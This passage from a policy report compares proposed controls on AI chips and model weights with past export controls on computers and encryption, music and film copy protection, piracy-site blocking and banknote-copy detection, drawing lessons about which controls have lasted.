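China can do more damage by withholding materials. It dominates the processing of rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets and some chipmaking equipment. In late September 2025, BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. Ten days later, China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met at the end of October, and both governments then suspended their new rules for a year.

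Weaker enforcement was therefore part of the harm to the United States, since the suspended American rule would have made it harder to hide a purchase behind a subsidiary. China had other grievances, including tariffs, so chip controls were not the only cause. China's threat may become less effective if it is used often. Liu and colleagues cite a study finding that China's 2010 cuts to rare-earth exports led other countries to develop new supplies and to innovate in the industries that used them.

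### The cost of lower limits

Efficiency gains add to these costs because a rule meant to cover the same AI capabilities must extend to smaller clusters and more ordinary chips, which have many more owners.

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of the number of owners. Outside the five largest American owners, the world had about 4.6 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. If each of the other owners had exactly 32,000, there would be about 145 of them, or 150 including the five largest. If each had 1,200, there would be about 3,800. The real numbers are lower because many owners have more than the minimum. An estimate for gaming cards can start from the online games shop Steam, which reported 132 million monthly users in 2021. If one in a hundred has a top card, that is about 1.3 million people.

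The table starts from a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP and assumes that checking each owner costs $10,000 a year.

| Smallest hardware covered | When the run fits on it, if the requirement falls 3× a year | If it falls 10× a year | Owners covered | Yearly cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 H100s | Today | Today | Up to 150 | $1.5 million |
| 1,200 H100s | 3 years | 17 months | Up to 3,800 | $38 million |
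| One RTX 5090 | 11 years | 5 years | 1.3 million | $13 billion |

The last row accounts only for arithmetic speed. A single card has too little memory to train a large model, so it might take longer to reach this point, or never reach it. But the number of owners will grow as companies and gamers buy more chips.

Almost all the additional owners would be harmless. If ten owners at each limit planned something dangerous, inspectors would check 14 innocent owners for each dangerous one at the highest limit, about 380 at the middle one and 130,000 at the lowest. Each check would also cost more relative to the owner's hardware. At $25,000 a chip, 32,000 H100s cost $800 million, and a $10,000 check would hardly matter. For someone with a $2,500 gaming card, the check would cost four times as much as the card.

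A government could make the checks cheaper by requiring less, for example by having shops record who buys the fastest cards. At $5 a sale, registering 1.3 million cards would cost $6.5 million. But the register would not show how the cards were used, and it would go out of date once owners began reselling them.

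## Historical cases: export controls on computers and encryption

Officials have struggled before with technical limits that gradually came to affect ordinary buyers. From 1949 the United States and its allies restricted computer sales to communist countries, and until the 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a weapon. Both controls used numerical limits that cheaper computing made out of date within a few years.

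### Limits on computing speed

The allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its members kept a common list of controlled goods and could block one another's sales. Until the mid-1980s, almost any computer sold to a communist country needed government approval. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the US government, explains that personal computers made this requirement unenforceable. Factories in many countries were making millions of them, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department stopped controlling machines such as the IBM PC-XT.

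Supercomputers still looked controllable, because they cost tens of millions of dollars and nearly all of them came from the United States or Japan. In 1984 those two countries agreed to coordinate supercomputer sales, at first using a list of the ten or so fastest models. In 1991 they replaced the list with a speed threshold of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), with each computer's speed calculated from its hardware. Many foreign buyers of computers above the threshold had to accept safeguards, which could include round-the-clock surveillance, reviews of the machine's activity records and limits on who could use it.

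CoCom dissolved in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to control. Under its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, members cannot block one another's exports. From 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Western Europe and Japan needed no licences, while Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing. China, Russia, India and Israel were in the third tier. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes how successive presidents kept raising that tier's performance limit.

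The first two limits in the table are general definitions of a supercomputer, and the others apply to civilian buyers in the third tier.

| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Machines outside effective control |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Some workstations exceed the limit by 1993 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 4,000 to 5,000 by mid-1995 (Stanford estimate) |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 (Stanford forecast) |
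| July 1999 | 12,300 | Linked clusters reach about 70,000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | A US weapons laboratory confirms the 70,000 figure |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | A single mass-market chip performs 3,000 to 4,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Eight-chip computers at 26,000 are about to go on general sale |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | A popular 32-chip server performs 190,000 |

The export limit on computer performance rose almost a thousandfold in under eleven years, growing by a factor of about 1.9 each year, but it still lagged behind the computers on the market. When Bill Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee asked him to raise the limit because the company's workstations now counted as supercomputers. By 2004 most new desktop computers performed 6,000 to 12,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), at least 30 times the threshold that defined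 a supercomputer in 1991.

### When a speed limit can work

Goodman and colleagues began with three conditions for a useful control. Some important military problems must require fast computers, some hostile country must be able to make use of such computers, and exporters must be able to keep the computers from it. From these conditions they derived two bounds:

lower bound = speed of the fastest computer that nobody can effectively control

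upper bound = lowest speed that is enough for an important military use

A limit can work only while the lower bound is below the upper one. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest uncontrollable computer, or of the fastest computer a hostile country can build itself if that is faster. Whether a computer is controllable depends on its size, how many the industry makes, how many companies sell it and how easily a buyer can upgrade it. Goodman and colleagues allowed up to two years after launch for a product to become too widespread to control.

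The estimated lower bound for mid-1995 was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research tasks began at about 7,000, and another, which included detailed weather forecasts and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. That left a usable range of roughly 5,000 to 7,000. But the lower bound was expected to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, which would put both groups of tasks within reach of uncontrollable machines.

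The upper bound can also move. Goodman and colleagues observed that the computing power needed for a given task tends to fall as algorithms improve, just as training requirements do in AI. Some famous tasks never needed much computing power. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite a report that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer, a quarter of the speed of machines whose spread nobody could control by 1995. But more demanding tasks can appear, so a limit that no longer prevents old uses may still hinder newer ones.

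The Stanford study recommended reviewing the limit at least once a year. It also suggested that most military uses were already possible on computers whose export could not be controlled, or would be by 2000. In January 1996 the government set its civilian limit at 7,000, the top of the usable range.

The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Export Controls* (1998) that the study lacked evidence that these computers were uncontrollable and had not assessed what hostile countries could do with them. After the change, computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997. This was a large saving for exporters, but it also meant that officials reviewed far fewer buyers.

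### Clusters and a new measure

Two years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) was harsher, calling the system "ineffective" because it controlled individual machines, and buyers could link many uncontrolled ones. Clusters of ordinary parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit that President Clinton had just announced. An Indian computing centre on the US export blacklist was advertising a cluster design.

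A cluster was an imperfect substitute. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were easier to build than to operate. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. So even when the controls could not keep computing power from a buyer, they could still make it take more time and skilled labour to use.

MTOPS was also becoming a poor measure of computer performance because it depended mainly on a chip's clock speed and took little account of memory or the connections between machines. Raising the limit would not have fixed this, and GAO recommended that a panel of experts look for alternatives.

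Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced the replacement, adjusted peak performance:

adjusted peak performance = weight × trillions of 64-bit operations a second

The weight was 0.9 for vector computers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. The new limit was 0.75, so a vector computer needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations a second, while a cluster of ordinary processors could reach 2.5 trillion without one. The Bureau chose the limit partly because Chinese clusters had already reached such speeds. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that 28 of 29 computers that the government had licensed under strict conditions since 2002 would no longer need a licence. In December 2009, the Wassenaar members agreed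 to raise the new limit too, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

The 2006 formula left out operations on short numbers because ordinary chips did so many of them that counting them made cheap machines look powerful. AI chips do most of their work on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so today's chip controls count many of the operations that the older formula excluded. A speed measure can therefore become obsolete when the dangerous use changes, even if the hardware stays the same.

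### Delay and information from the computer controls

Goodman and colleagues judged that the computer controls worked well during the Cold War, and found few successful covert purchases of the fastest Western machines in that period. McLoughlin and Fergusson point to the poor state of Soviet-bloc technology after the bloc collapsed. Central planning probably explains much of that weakness, and neither study separates the effect of central planning from that of CoCom's controls.

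The controls of the 1990s did less to deny computing power, but they still gave the government information. Under a 1997 law, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above a set speed to a third-tier country, and other departments had ten days to object. The government also had to check such machines after delivery. In early 2002 it had a backlog of about 700 checks, some on computers by then too slow to matter, and an official testified that China had denied access to advanced machines.

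Sometimes the information helped investigators locate and recover computers. Russia evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, but after two years of negotiation it agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre. A distributor in Hong Kong sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute without a licence, and the machine went back to the United States in 1997. These recoveries were possible because the computers were physical objects, and few enough to pursue one by one.

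The government made less use of the delay. The president's August 2000 report to Congress discussed only 22 of the 172 known military uses for computers below the new limit. GAO urged the Defense Department to work out what countermeasures it needed against countries with better computers, but by 2006 the department had not done so.

### Encryption and the 40-bit limit

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number that an eavesdropper may have to try. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the main aims of the American export rules were to delay the spread of strong encryption, which would make foreign messages harder to read, and to let the government learn about and influence commercial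 products.

In 1992 the government and the software industry agreed on terms for exporting mass-market programs. The programs could encrypt messages with keys of up to 40 bits and could use numbers of up to 512 bits to agree on a key with another computer. Those longer numbers are easier to attack than their length suggests because key agreement relies on different mathematics. The Council found no analysis behind the 40-bit figure and thought it was probably a political compromise.

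In 1995 a French researcher used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to find a 40-bit key in eight days. The following January, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer. It tested 830,000 keys a second, so trying them all would have taken

2^40 ÷ 830,000 ≈ 1.3 million seconds, or 15 days.

The same computer would have needed about 2,750 years to try every 56-bit key, the length used in the American encryption standard of the time. But in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a special-purpose machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

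Export limits on computer speed and encryption key length stayed fixed while computers improved. As a result, exporters faced restrictions on more and more ordinary sales, and people who used legally exported encryption software became less secure each year.

The Council nevertheless concluded that the controls had delayed the spread of encryption abroad. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign companies offered general-purpose software with encryption built in. But few people used encryption in the United States either, so a lack of interest probably explained part of the delay. Major powers wrote their own encryption and did not need American products. The controls were therefore less effective against the governments whose messages American intelligence most wanted to read than against ordinary foreign users.

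Export controls also interfered with products that were not meant to keep messages secret. For example, most sites that distributed Kerberos, a program that checks users' identities, removed all its encryption code to avoid breaking the rules, although the identity checks relied on that code.

### PGP, the Clipper chip and the Bernstein case

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong encryption. People soon copied it over the internet to other countries. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book, which people could legally export, and volunteers abroad later scanned a printed version back into a computer. The export rules could discourage a company with foreign sales to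 lose, but the government couldn't use them to take back a free program that people abroad had already copied.

The government also tried to offer strong encryption that it could still read. Its Clipper chip, announced in April 1993, used 80-bit keys and sent a protected copy of each conversation's key along with the encrypted conversation. Investigators with legal authority could unlock this copy using keys the government held, an arrangement called key escrow. AT&T had planned to sell a telephone encryption device without this access. The government persuaded it to use Clipper instead and agreed to buy many of the devices, which cost over $1,000 each.

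In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's own Bell Laboratories, found that users could make the government's copy of the key useless while keeping Clipper's strong encryption and still talking to other Clipper users. The federal standards agency, NIST (1994), replied that the technology still met its basic aim.

Blaze (2011) argues in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the scheme would have failed even without this flaw. The store of keys would have attracted spies, and Clipper required a special chip just as software was making encryption almost free. Criminals also had little reason to choose a product that the government had said it could read.

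The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the export rules in court in 1995. He wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student, and argued that making him get a licence first violated his right to free speech. A federal judge agreed in 1996, and a divided appeals panel upheld the ruling in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's ruling so that more judges could hear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they did. The case put pressure on the government but produced no binding appeals ruling that source code is protected speech.

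### The relaxation of 2000 and its late cost

The National Research Council recommended in 1996 that the government promote the wide use of encryption. It also wanted 56-bit products to be easy to export and the limit to rise periodically, Tech Monitor reported. In January 2000 the government went further, giving up most of the delay its controls had caused while still collecting some information. Companies could sell retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review, and people could publish source code online if they notified the government.

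Police had warned that strong encryption would defeat wiretaps. Blaze cites official figures for 2010, when investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. They could often get messages or keys from a suspect's computer instead. Those figures predate the strong encryption now common on smartphones, so they show only that encryption had not defeated wiretaps by 2010.

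The old limits caused unexpected damage long after the law dropped them. Software companies had built export-grade encryption into web browsers and servers, and many programs still accepted it. In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack that forced a browser and a website to use the old 512-bit keys. More than a quarter of encrypted web servers still accepted such keys, and breaking one cost about $100 in rented computing.

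Two months later, other researchers disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of agreeing on encryption keys. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. After a week of initial computation, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute. Both attacks exploited weaknesses that the US government had required in exported software, and both put Americans at risk as well as foreigners.

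### Chips as computers, weights as code

As with the computers of the 1990s, officials can calculate the speed of AI chips and inspectors can find them. Buyers can also get around the controls by linking permitted machines or getting restricted ones through other countries, as the smuggling cases show. The Stanford framework therefore applies to AI chips with little change. Its lower bound becomes the largest cluster that regulators cannot control, and its upper bound becomes the smallest cluster that can train a dangerous model.

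Suppose those clusters have the computing power of 1,200 and 32,000 H100s today. If uncontrolled clusters become 1.4 times as powerful each year and the training requirement falls threefold a year, the bounds meet after 2.3 years. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, they meet after 15 months. In this example the gap closes mainly because training methods improve, whereas in the 1990s it closed mainly because hardware got faster.

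Today's chip controls have one clear advantage over the earlier controls on computers, because AI chips are harder to replace. By the late 1990s, a government laboratory could build a powerful cluster from office computers that dozens of companies sold. AI chips come from far fewer companies, and gaming cards, the closest equivalent to those office computers, are a poor substitute in large training runs.

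Model weights are more like encryption code, because nobody can recall the copies once they spread, as happened with LLaMA. Bernstein's argument might also protect people who publish weights, but it would apply less straightforwardly, because he wrote his program partly to explain an idea to other scientists, and people cannot read weights in that way.

The biggest difference between encryption software and leading AI models is how hard they are to replace. A skilled programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics on a home computer, so deleting every copy of PGP would have achieved little. Nobody can recreate a leading model's weights from a description of how the model works. Replacing them would take a training run that only a few organisations can afford. A government can identify those organisations in advance, but it could not have identified everyone able to write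 another program like PGP.

Training a model of a given ability costs less as methods improve, and once a developer publishes the weights, others can use the model without paying to train it. Controls on models of that ability therefore become more like the controls on encryption every year.

The mild consequences of relaxing export controls on encryption are weak evidence that releasing any AI model would be safe. Encryption can hide a crime but does not provide the knowledge to commit one, and it protects far more people than it endangers. A model that could help someone design a pathogen would create a different kind of risk.

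FREAK and Logjam are a more direct warning for plans to build controls into AI chips. A government can repeal a licence requirement in a day, but a lock or remote access feature would remain in every chip already sold. Attackers could look for flaws in it for as long as people used those chips.

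## Historical cases: copy protection, file sharing and banknotes

The music and film industries have spent decades trying to stop people from copying files that, like model weights, work equally well wherever they are. They pressed for rules on recorders and players and took action against the companies and websites that distributed copies. Most of these controls failed or only partly worked. Central banks have had more lasting success with controls that stop copiers and image software from reproducing banknotes.

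### Recorders and DVD players

On cassette tape, each copy of a copy sounded worse than the last. Digital recorders, which reached consumers in the 1980s, removed this limit. The US *Audio Home Recording Act of 1992* therefore banned digital music recorders that lacked a "serial copy management system" or an equivalent. A recorder with this system reads codes stored with the music that show whether the music is under copyright and whether the recording is an original. It makes any number of copies from an original but does not copy a copy.

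The Act left out personal computers, because copying music is not their main purpose. In 1998 the record industry tried to stop sales of the Rio, a portable player that held about an hour of music in the compressed MP3 format. Judge O'Scannlain (1999), writing for an appeals court in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, ruled that the Act did not cover the Rio. The player copied songs from a computer's hard drive, which did not count as a music recording because it also held programs.

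Adding the copy limit to the Rio would have achieved nothing anyway, because MP3 files generally carried no copyright codes and the technical standard required recorders to treat music without codes as original. O'Scannlain accepted that people could "launder" music by passing it through a computer, and concluded that Congress seemed to have left this loophole on purpose. A later court used the same reasoning to exempt car systems that copy CDs to a hard drive, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *I'm in Love with My Car and the Digital Audio Recording Device*.

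Film studios instead encrypted the films on DVDs, and only licensed players had the keys to decrypt them. A 1998 law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, also banned tools for breaking copy protection. In 1999 programmers nevertheless published DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. A computer that plays a DVD has to decrypt the film, so both the key and the film pass through a machine that its owner controls.

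*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft researchers, calls this kind of weakness "break once, break everywhere", because a method that defeats one player defeats them all. DeCSS spread through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, despite the law. The encryption failed to stop copying, but DVDs still sold far better than the industry had hoped, because buyers liked the price and the terms.

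General-purpose computers defeated both controls because their owners can install programs that ignore the rules, whereas a music recorder or DVD player does only what its maker designed it to do. Congress could have required a check in every computer, but that would have burdened all users just to restrict copying.

### Why one copy can be enough

Biddle and colleagues argue that copy protection cannot keep popular works from spreading. They assume that some buyers will always be able to get an unprotected copy, that people will share copies if they can and want to, and that those people have fast connections to one another. Ordinary users then don't need to break the protection, because they can download a copy from someone who has. *DarkNet* (2002), on the blog Freedom to Tinker, summed this up as "break once, infringe anywhere".

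Stronger copy protection helps little when people can share unprotected copies. Suppose everyone who has an unprotected copy of a film gives a copy to one new person each day, so the number of copies doubles daily. If 1,000 buyers break the protection at the start, about a million people have the film after ten days. If the protection is a thousand times better and only one buyer breaks it, reaching a million people takes 20 days, just ten days longer.

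The argument depends on people being able to find each other. Biddle and colleagues accept that even weak protection would be highly effective if people shared only within small, isolated groups. A government or copyright owner might therefore achieve more by disrupting distribution than by improving copy protection.

### Napster, Grokster and networks without a centre

Napster, which started in 1999, left songs on its users' own computers and ran a central index showing who had which songs. The index gave the record industry a target. Courts ordered Napster to block searches for certain works and later to police its network for all copyrighted music, and users left as the index shrank.

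Gnutella, the next popular network, had no central index. Each user's computer passed search requests on to others, nobody ran the network, and anyone could write software for it. Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software, did not run a central index either. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that a company that distributes a product and promotes its use for copyright infringement is liable when users infringe, and Grokster closed that year. Copyright owners could use the ruling against such companies, but anyone could still put the same file-sharing method into a new program.

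These networks still had weak points. Most Gnutella users downloaded files without offering any, so a tiny fraction of computers supplied most of the music. Copyright owners could find these computers' internet addresses, and they began to threaten and sue the people who shared the most. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) reviews the results. Well-publicised legal threats in the United States made people share less, but most of the files remained available. A Swedish law that made it easier to take file sharers to court raised music sales by 36% for six months, but then enforcement slackened and sales returned to normal. Suing ordinary people was also expensive and unpopular, so copyright owners turned to websites.

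### What happened when governments closed or blocked sites

In January 2012 the US government shut down Megaupload, a site that stored 25 million gigabytes of users' files, many of them pirated films. *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) measured the effect on legal film sales by comparing 12 countries. In the month before the closure, nearly 17% of internet users in Spain had visited Megaupload or its sister site, compared with under 2% in the United States. Relative to their earlier trend, sales rose most where the site had been most popular, as would be expected if the closure moved people to legal films. Over the 18 weeks after the closure, the studios' revenue from digital sales and rentals was 6.5 to 8.5% higher than it would otherwise have been.

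Britain instead made internet providers block their customers' access to sites, which left the files online. Courts ordered providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. Danaher and colleagues used records from a company that tracks volunteers' browsing, covering 24,620 people for the 2014 blocks. They compared changes in browsing among heavy users of the blocked sites with those among people who had used the sites little or not at all.

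After The Pirate Bay was blocked in 2012, its users went to other pirate sites or used a virtual private network (VPN), which can get around a national block by hiding the user's location. After larger blocks in 2014, visits to the blocked sites fell by 88%, visits to other pirate sites also fell, and people took out new legal subscriptions. Danaher and colleagues think the larger blocks worked because many people no longer knew of another site they trusted, and finding one took effort.

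| Action | Were the pirated files removed? | Effect on legal viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Closure of Megaupload, 2012 | Yes | Digital film revenue up 6.5–8.5% |
| Closure of Kino.to, a German site that linked to films stored elsewhere | No | No increase |
| Britain blocks The Pirate Bay, 2012 | No | No lasting increase |
| Britain blocks 19 sites, 2013 | No | Visits to legal sites up 8% |
| Britain blocks 53 sites, 2014 | No | Visits to legal sites up 7–12% |
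| Closure of MegafilmesHD, a Brazilian link site, 2015 | No | Netflix visits up 6% |

The percentages in the British and Brazilian studies apply only to people who had used the affected sites. In 2014 they amounted to one extra visit to a legal site per person every four to six months. The British data cover only three months after each block, so the effect may have faded afterwards as people found new sites.

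The closure of MegafilmesHD in Brazil is a partial exception to the rule that closing a single link site does nothing. Danaher, Hersh and Smith (2025), in *From Bootleg to Binge*, followed 2,557 internet users and found that those affected by the closure made 20% more visits to similar pirate sites and also visited Netflix more. MegafilmesHD had been unusually convenient, with a Portuguese interface and a huge selection of films, so its competitors were poorer substitutes. Students and unemployed people were less likely than others to turn to Netflix, probably because of the price.

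Three later waves of blocking in India and Brazil, which ITIF's *Public Knowledge vs Progress Debate on Website Blocking in US and Elsewhere* (2024) dates to between 2019 and 2021, raised legal use by 3 to 8%. Much of this evidence comes from one group of researchers. Their centre at Carnegie Mellon University has received gifts of $1 million a year from the film industry in recent years, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*. The researchers say the funders have no control over their results, and they did publish their finding that the 2012 block failed. Another study found only a marginal rise in television viewing after blocks, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds*.

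### Blocking the wrong sites

Blocking many sites quickly can also harm people who have nothing to do with piracy. Italy's Piracy Shield system, which began with live football, gives internet providers 30 minutes to block a reported address. APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025) found that in June 2025 the system was blocking 10,918 numerical internet addresses and 18,849 website names. One numerical address can serve dozens of unrelated websites, and hosting companies give old addresses to new customers. The researchers confirmed that the system, which had earlier disrupted Google Drive, was blocking more than 500 sites unrelated to streaming. Meanwhile, pirates moved to new addresses, often rented ones.

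Marcus, Bogucki and Griffith (2026), in *The Benefits and Costs of Website-Blocking Legislation*, blame such errors partly on incentives, since copyright owners ask for the blocks but internet companies and the public bear the costs. They want copyright owners to pay a share of these costs and to be liable for damage from excessive blocking.

### Cheap legal alternatives

Marcus and colleagues consider cheaper and more convenient legal services a better remedy for piracy than blocking alone. The average internet user accessed pirated films 2.6 times a month in January 2017 and 0.9 times a month at the end of 2023. They attribute the decline to wider legal supply and lower prices, but blocking also spread in those years, so it is unclear from the trend alone how much each contributed. In a 2023 survey of more than 25,000 people in the European Union, 43% of those who used illegal sources said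 lower prices might make them stop.

Biddle and colleagues had made a similar recommendation in 2002. They advised sellers to compete with piracy on convenience and cost, and warned that strong copy protection could backfire by making the legal product less useful than the pirated one.

### Why banknote detection has lasted

Colour copiers and scanners made it easier to counterfeit money, so the central banks of the G10, a group of large economies, set up a study group in the early 1990s. Its successor, the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, has 36 central banks and note printers as members. In 2004 it announced a system that prevents computers and imaging tools from capturing or reproducing protected notes.

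The system uses a digital watermark, a pattern hidden in the note's artwork that software can detect. When someone tries to copy a protected note, the copier or program stops and alerts the user, according to Currency News. Many notes also carry a visible pattern of small rings that colour copiers recognise. The central banks gave software makers the detection code for free, and Adobe added it to its image editor Photoshop in October 2003, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004). Makers adopted the code voluntarily. The central banks' contract for the watermark runs until the end of 2029.

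Biddle and colleagues had predicted that watermark detectors would fail for music and film. They pointed out that a player with a detector is less useful than one without, so manufacturers would not add one unless the law forced them to. They also expected someone to extract the secret key from a detector, making the hardware useless within days, although people would keep it for years.

Controls on copying banknotes largely avoid these problems. Few customers want to copy money, so a manufacturer loses almost no sales by blocking it. Some designers have complained, however, that the controls interfere with lawful pictures of banknotes. Central banks design every note, so they can put the mark on all of them. A few companies make most colour copiers and professional image software.

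A determined counterfeiter can use a program without the detector, but someone still has to print each fake convincingly and risk arrest when spending it. By contrast, millions of people can watch one unprotected copy of a film at no further risk to the person who copied it.

The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group says counterfeiting remains low overall. This is weak evidence that the detectors work, since special paper, holograms and policing also deter counterfeiters. Manufacturers and the public have accepted the control for more than 20 years, which is the clearer achievement.

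### The conditions for success, applied to AI models

| Control | Who must cooperate | What the check looks for | What one escaped copy allows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music copy limits | Makers of recorders, but not of computers | Codes that many files lacked | Unlimited copying | Failed |
| DVD encryption | Makers of licensed players | A valid key | Unlimited copying | Failed to stop copying |
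| Site blocking | The main internet providers | A site's name or address, which can change | Copying through sites not yet blocked | Modest rise in legal use |
| Banknote detection | A few makers of copiers and image software | A mark on every protected note | A picture that someone must still print and spend | Has lasted over 20 years |

Few companies make AI chips, as with colour copiers. A government could ask them to build chips that block a banned model. The chip could detect an exact copy of the model's weights, but fine-tuning or compressing the model changes them, so the check would also have to detect altered versions. Many businesses want to run open-weight models for lawful purposes, and they would prefer chips without the check.

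Even a perfect detector could not separate harmful from lawful use, because both rely on the same model file. The same model can find software flaws for an attacker or for an engineer who repairs them. Banknote detectors avoid this problem because hardly anyone has a lawful reason to make a realistic copy of a note. The harm from a model depends on what the user asks and does with the answer. The operator of a closed model can at least see the requests.

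Some AI tools are more like banknotes. An add-on that makes an image generator produce fake nudes of a particular woman is a separate file with hardly any lawful use, so a hosting site can delete it without affecting other users of the main model, though copies may survive elsewhere. A design for a pathogen, like a picture of a banknote, does little harm until someone makes the physical object, so governments could have DNA manufacturers screen orders. Screening would become less effective if small laboratories could make the DNA themselves.

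Cheap, convenient closed models could draw people away from unguarded ones, much as Netflix drew viewers away from pirated films. If a guarded service is better and costs little, most people have no reason to look for an unguarded model, and fewer will learn how to run one. But film pirates can get the same films from a legal service, whereas someone planning an attack wants help that a guarded service refuses. Guarded services can therefore reduce casual misuse, but they are unlikely to win over the people governments worry about most.
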